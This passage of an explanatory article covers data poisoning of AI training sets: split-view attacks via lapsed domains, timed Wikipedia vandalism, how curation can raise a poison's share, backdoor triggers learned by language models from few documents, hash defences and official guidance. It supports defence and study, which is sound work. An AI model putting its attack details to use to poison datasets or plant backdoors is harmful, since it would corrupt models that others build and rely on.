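| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models, though the exact figures for the two largest are uncertain. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundredth as much poison left an effect of 2.3 points, almost the same as the 2.6 points in the table. These results used poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which filters can easily catch. When the researchers removed the labels that marked it as a conversation, no effect remained in the largest model.

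Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable after post-training. The two studies overlap in model size only around one billion parameters, and they measured different things. Ordinary web text contains a lot about Boeing and Airbus, which may help correct a bias, but nothing about an attacker's private trigger, so clean data may not weaken that association. This could explain the different trends, but neither study tested it.

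### When curation helps the attacker

Carlini and colleagues also considered curation, in an appendix to the 2023 version of their paper, and came to nearly the opposite view. They argued that selecting a small part of Common Crawl can increase the share of poisoned text. For example, a single megabyte of poison could make up 9.1% of the Oromo text in CC-100.

The two arguments concern different quantities. Suppose p is the poisoned share of the crawled pages, s is the fraction of poisoned pages that survive curation, and k is the fraction of all pages that survive. The poisoned share of the finished training set is then

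p′ = p · s / k

Filtering can only reduce the number of poisoned pages, because s is at most 1, but it raises their share whenever they survive more often than other pages. In the Oromo example, k is tiny because the language filter discards almost the entire archive, while the appendix assumes that the poison gets through. The whole Oromo collection would then be about 11 megabytes. Even in the much larger English portion, the megabyte's share would be 4,800 times its share of the archive.

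Graf and colleagues' figures fit this formula. Their filters removed 94.5% of the pages with malicious comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with ordinary comments. The number of poisoned pages therefore fell by a factor of 18, but their share among pages with comments fell by only about a quarter.

Curation therefore protects best against simple backdoors, if those depend on a fixed number of poisoned documents. It protects less against attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the training data, and may make them easier in a language with little text online.

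The new owner of a lapsed domain also has more influence over whether a page passes a quality filter than someone who posts a comment, because the result depends largely on the rest of the page, which the commenter cannot change. Filters can strongly favour certain text. Godey and colleagues hid 35 exam-style questions from three tests among about 100,000 web documents, and one widely used quality filter ranked all the questions from two of the tests in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would raise those questions' share of the data about twentyfold. The questions were harmless, but malicious text in a similar style might benefit too.

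All of this applies differently to split-view poisoning of image datasets, because the attacker swaps the images after LAION has filtered them and published the list.

### Models whose data pipelines are not public

The companies behind the most capable models do not publish their full data pipelines, so outsiders cannot calculate s or k for them. The 5.5% survival figure comes from one open pipeline, and a company with stricter filters might let through much less. The finding that about 3.4% of pages have comment sections should apply more widely because it describes the web, although companies may crawl different pages.

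The best-supported result for large models is that they can learn a simple trigger from a tiny share of their data. This held for every model size that Souly and colleagues tested and, with many more samples, for a model with 24 billion parameters. The threshold of 250 documents is less certain beyond 13 billion parameters, and it may not hold for more complicated behaviour.

The evidence on post-training is harder to generalize. Graf and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and used only instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues used a fuller post-training process, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this. Many companies also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how well poison survives it.

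## Disclosure, defences and reception

Carlini and colleagues reported the split-view attack to the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study and asked them to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image beside its link. Six datasets now include these hashes: CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them. COYO-700M and VGG Face still had none as of the paper's 2024 version.

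Hashes protect downloaders only if they are checked. Only one of the six most popular download programs for PubFig included a hash check, and the same was true of the six for FaceScrub. Large datasets were easier to fix, because the researchers could add an optional check to the download tool img2dataset. They also posted their own hashes for datasets whose original or nearly original images they still had.

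### What the hash check costs

CC-3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. When the researchers downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, probably harmlessly in most cases. A client that rejected images with mismatched hashes would have trained on only 38% of those still online. CC-3M was five years old by then, and a newer dataset would probably lose less.

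Perceptual hashes, like those in COYO-700M, would keep many of these images, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image with a matching hash. Carlini and colleagues concluded that securing a dataset without shrinking it would require new kinds of defence. A maintainer could also distribute the images directly, but would lose the advantages of sharing links.

Another weakness of hashes added after a dataset's release is that they may be computed from different files than the ones the maintainer first saw. The researchers had a copy of the CC-3M images from 2018, but nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so its hashes must come from a later download. If an attacker had already replaced an image by then, the check would accept the replacement.

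### LAION's re-release and newer datasets

LAION (2024) credits the paper for the hashes it computed in early 2023 to keep false images out of LAION-5B. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in the dataset to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew it. LAION then compared its hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images, which let it find and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening them. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

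Each link in the new list comes with a hash of the image file, according to heise online's news report *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION writes that users can compare hashes to allow only previously checked images into a training set, but this works only for those who do. In June 2026, one part of the dataset had 4,269 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. LAION had not yet added a description there that could tell users about comparing hashes.

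The two accounts differ on the kind of hash. Carlini and colleagues write that LAION's datasets use SHA-256, while LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions. LAION may have computed all three. The difference matters little for lapsed domains, because the buyer would have to match the hash of an image that someone else made, and nobody has a practical way to do that even with MD5. But cryptographers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so a website owner who planned an attack before LAION computed its hashes could prepare a matching pair, which SHA-256 would prevent.

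Other maintainers have been inconsistent about providing cryptographic hashes. Three datasets released after the preprint, with about a billion images between them, had none. But *DataComp* (2023), released two months after the preprint, introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images in which each entry includes a SHA-256 hash, with the explanation "Safeguard for data poisoning". CommonPool's makers had downloaded the images while building the list, so they could compute the hashes from the files they had inspected. They did not distribute the images, so every user has to collect them from the web again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out.

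The table shows which datasets have hashes. The entries for all but CommonPool come from the 2024 version of the paper.

| Datasets | Images listed | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | 160,000 | Yes, before the warning |
| CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M, LAION-5B | 6.3 billion | Yes, after the warning |
| COYO-700M, VGG Face | 750 million | No |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | 1.0 billion | No, although they came out after the preprint |
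| DataComp CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Yes, from the start |

### Protecting Wikipedia's dumps

To make the copying times unpredictable, Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order. The attacker would then know only that the copying will happen at some point during the dump. If a bad edit lasts Δ hours and the dump takes T hours, the chance that the process copies the article while the edit is live is about Δ/T. The researchers took 2.5 hours as the average time to detect vandalism and 24 hours as the length of the dump. The share of articles protected is then

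1 − Δ/T = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

(The paper gives 89.5%.)

This is probably a little optimistic. By the researchers' count, about 10% of reversions take longer than a day, and these alone bring the average to at least 2.4 hours. Another 22% take between an hour and a day, which raises it above 2.5 hours. An attacker with several accounts could also repeat the edit each time someone reverts it.

Random ordering would cut the attacker's chance of success from perhaps a third to about a tenth. The first figure is the 32% of bad edits that outlast the attacker's timing error of about an hour. It is a fairer baseline for the remaining 10% than the 6.5% estimate for the 2022 process, which rests on worst-case assumptions for the attacker.

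A more thorough defence is to delay the release. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Based on measured reversion times, waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the share of vandalism that survives from 50% to 10%. Wikimedia would apply only trusted moderators' changes, because an attacker might otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

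Both defences are weaker for articles and small language editions that few people watch, so an attacker could target those. An attacker could also make changes that look valid to a human reader but affect what a model learns.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but there is little sign that Wikimedia adopted either defence. The old dump process still processed articles in numerical order in September 2025, and the newer one does not in itself randomise the order or hold back recent edits. It is unclear whether the warning influenced the new process.

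Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no trusted first copy to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggested that clients accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would also discard material that appears only once, and they left the details to future work. They also proposed public logs of each dataset's links, captions and hashes, which would make it harder for a compromised maintainer to give different clients different lists.

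### The reviewers' objection

The IEEE symposium's programme committee accepted the paper for its concrete examples and measurements, but published two reservations with it. The main one was that the attack "appears effective only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent". The committee therefore thought the paper exposed neither a fundamental flaw in established security mechanisms nor a new, underexplored vulnerability.

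The authors agreed that the attack works only when a dataset lacks protection, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked it. They compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into input such as a web form. Programmers have long known how to prevent SQL injection, but it remains a danger because they do not always do so. The authors added that LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

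The committee's objection about novelty was reasonable. Attackers had been buying lapsed domains for years to exploit the trust attached to them, including those of defunct banks, and checking hashes is a standard defence. The paper's main contribution is its evidence that this old weakness affected datasets in current use, that the domains were cheap to buy and that people were still downloading the images.

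The reply overstates how widespread the problem was by 2024. CommonPool, which is larger than all the other datasets in the table combined, had come with hashes since April 2023. The comparison with SQL injection is also imperfect, though the difference helps the authors' case. Writing a safe database query takes a programmer very little effort, whereas the hash check would have made a CC-3M user discard 62% of the available images. Maintainers therefore had a better reason than neglect for leaving the check out.

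The objection also applies only to split-view poisoning, since hashes do not protect against frontrunning. The authors could have made this point in their reply but did not.

The committee's other reservation was that the paper said too little about defences, such as how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones, and about whether poisoning would be feasible at scale. The published reply does not address either point. For images, the domain prices and download counts are good evidence that large-scale poisoning is feasible. For Wikipedia, the doubt is justified, because Carlini et al. themselves wrote that its limits on editing make poisoning rates as high as their estimates unlikely ever to occur. But later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that a simple backdoor may not need that scale.

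### From preprint to official advice

News coverage began within weeks of the preprint. Fast Company told readers in a March 2023 headline that they could poison AI datasets for $60. Lightning AI, which makes tools for AI developers, described Google's researchers as "intentionally poisoning datasets" in an article title. Both headlines are misleading, because $60 was the price of access and the researchers did not poison any public dataset.

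The 2023 Black Hat talk brought the work to security professionals. Carlini often stressed how much trust the datasets required. In the slides for one talk, he told anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in the previous six months, "you have trusted me not to poison you". He also showed a joke version of his server code that would return a poisoned image only if a setting called "does_nicholas_feel_evil_today" was on.

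In the joint guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand call both attacks "viable threats" for anyone who uses web-scale data. Much of their advice follows the paper closely: publish and check hashes, randomise or delay snapshots, and trust an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They go further than the paper by advising organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists.

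The agencies also want maintainers to download their datasets again periodically and remove or review anything that has changed. This would be a lot of work, since Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45%, had changed within nine months of its release.

In their guidance, the agencies present the numbers less carefully than the paper does. They write that effective poisoning can cost as little as $60, but that estimate did not account for captions, and the training test had a much larger budget. They also repeat the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia without mentioning the limits on editing. Their endorsement shows they took the threat seriously, but they offer no new evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed.

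MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists split-view poisoning as an "exercise", a label it also gives to other demonstrations by researchers. It classes real attacks as "incidents", such as ShadowRay, in which unknown attackers exploited computing clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. In its step-by-step description of split-view poisoning, MITRE reports that the researchers bought the domains, but says only that an adversary "could" upload poisoned data.

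*Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum by Shay Hershkovitz for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026), blurs this distinction. It presents the work of Carlini et al. as one of four "real-world" cases and attributes it to "technically sophisticated adversaries". The detailed account correctly says that researchers demonstrated the attacks, but then wrongly refers to "contaminated training sources" and to backdoors that survive later training. The researchers contaminated no public source and did not test whether poison survives later training. Another of the four cases, on the dosage of the blood thinner warfarin, was also a laboratory study.

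### Evidence of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In CC-3M, they examined domains that hosted more than ten images and compared the current pictures with the originals. One domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison by hash turned up two more, but these still had the same owners. Their registrations had lapsed for a time, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

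For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the November 2021 release with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They no longer had the original images, so they used the CLIP embeddings computed from them. By August 2022, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This makes it less likely that the hashes added later match images an attacker had already swapped.

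The search could easily have missed a small attack. The inspected domains were about 0.1% of those with changed images, and the CC-3M search left out domains with ten images or fewer. Looking for new owners would also miss anyone who broke into a website or already owned it. The LAION-400M comparison would not show attacks after August 2022.

People have also tried to influence other AI systems through the data they learn from, though the effects are often uncertain. The clearest case is still Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. But Tay learned directly from conversations, so its failure is weak evidence of how poisoning would affect models trained on filtered web data.

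The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is closer to the attacks in the paper. INSS reports more than 1,900 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, and concludes that the operation successfully poisons AI training data. The links are evidence of an attempt to influence Wikipedia. To support the claim about AI, INSS notes that chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's material, but this does not show that training on the material changed the models, because many chatbots can also search the web while answering.

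Some people openly try to poison models. The tool Nightshade lets artists alter their pictures to harm image generators trained on them without permission. Poison Fountain, a 2026 campaign, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. Because its supporters control the websites, they don't need lapsed domains or well-timed edits. Their material still has to get through data curation, though, and the campaign's existence is not evidence that any of it has changed a model.
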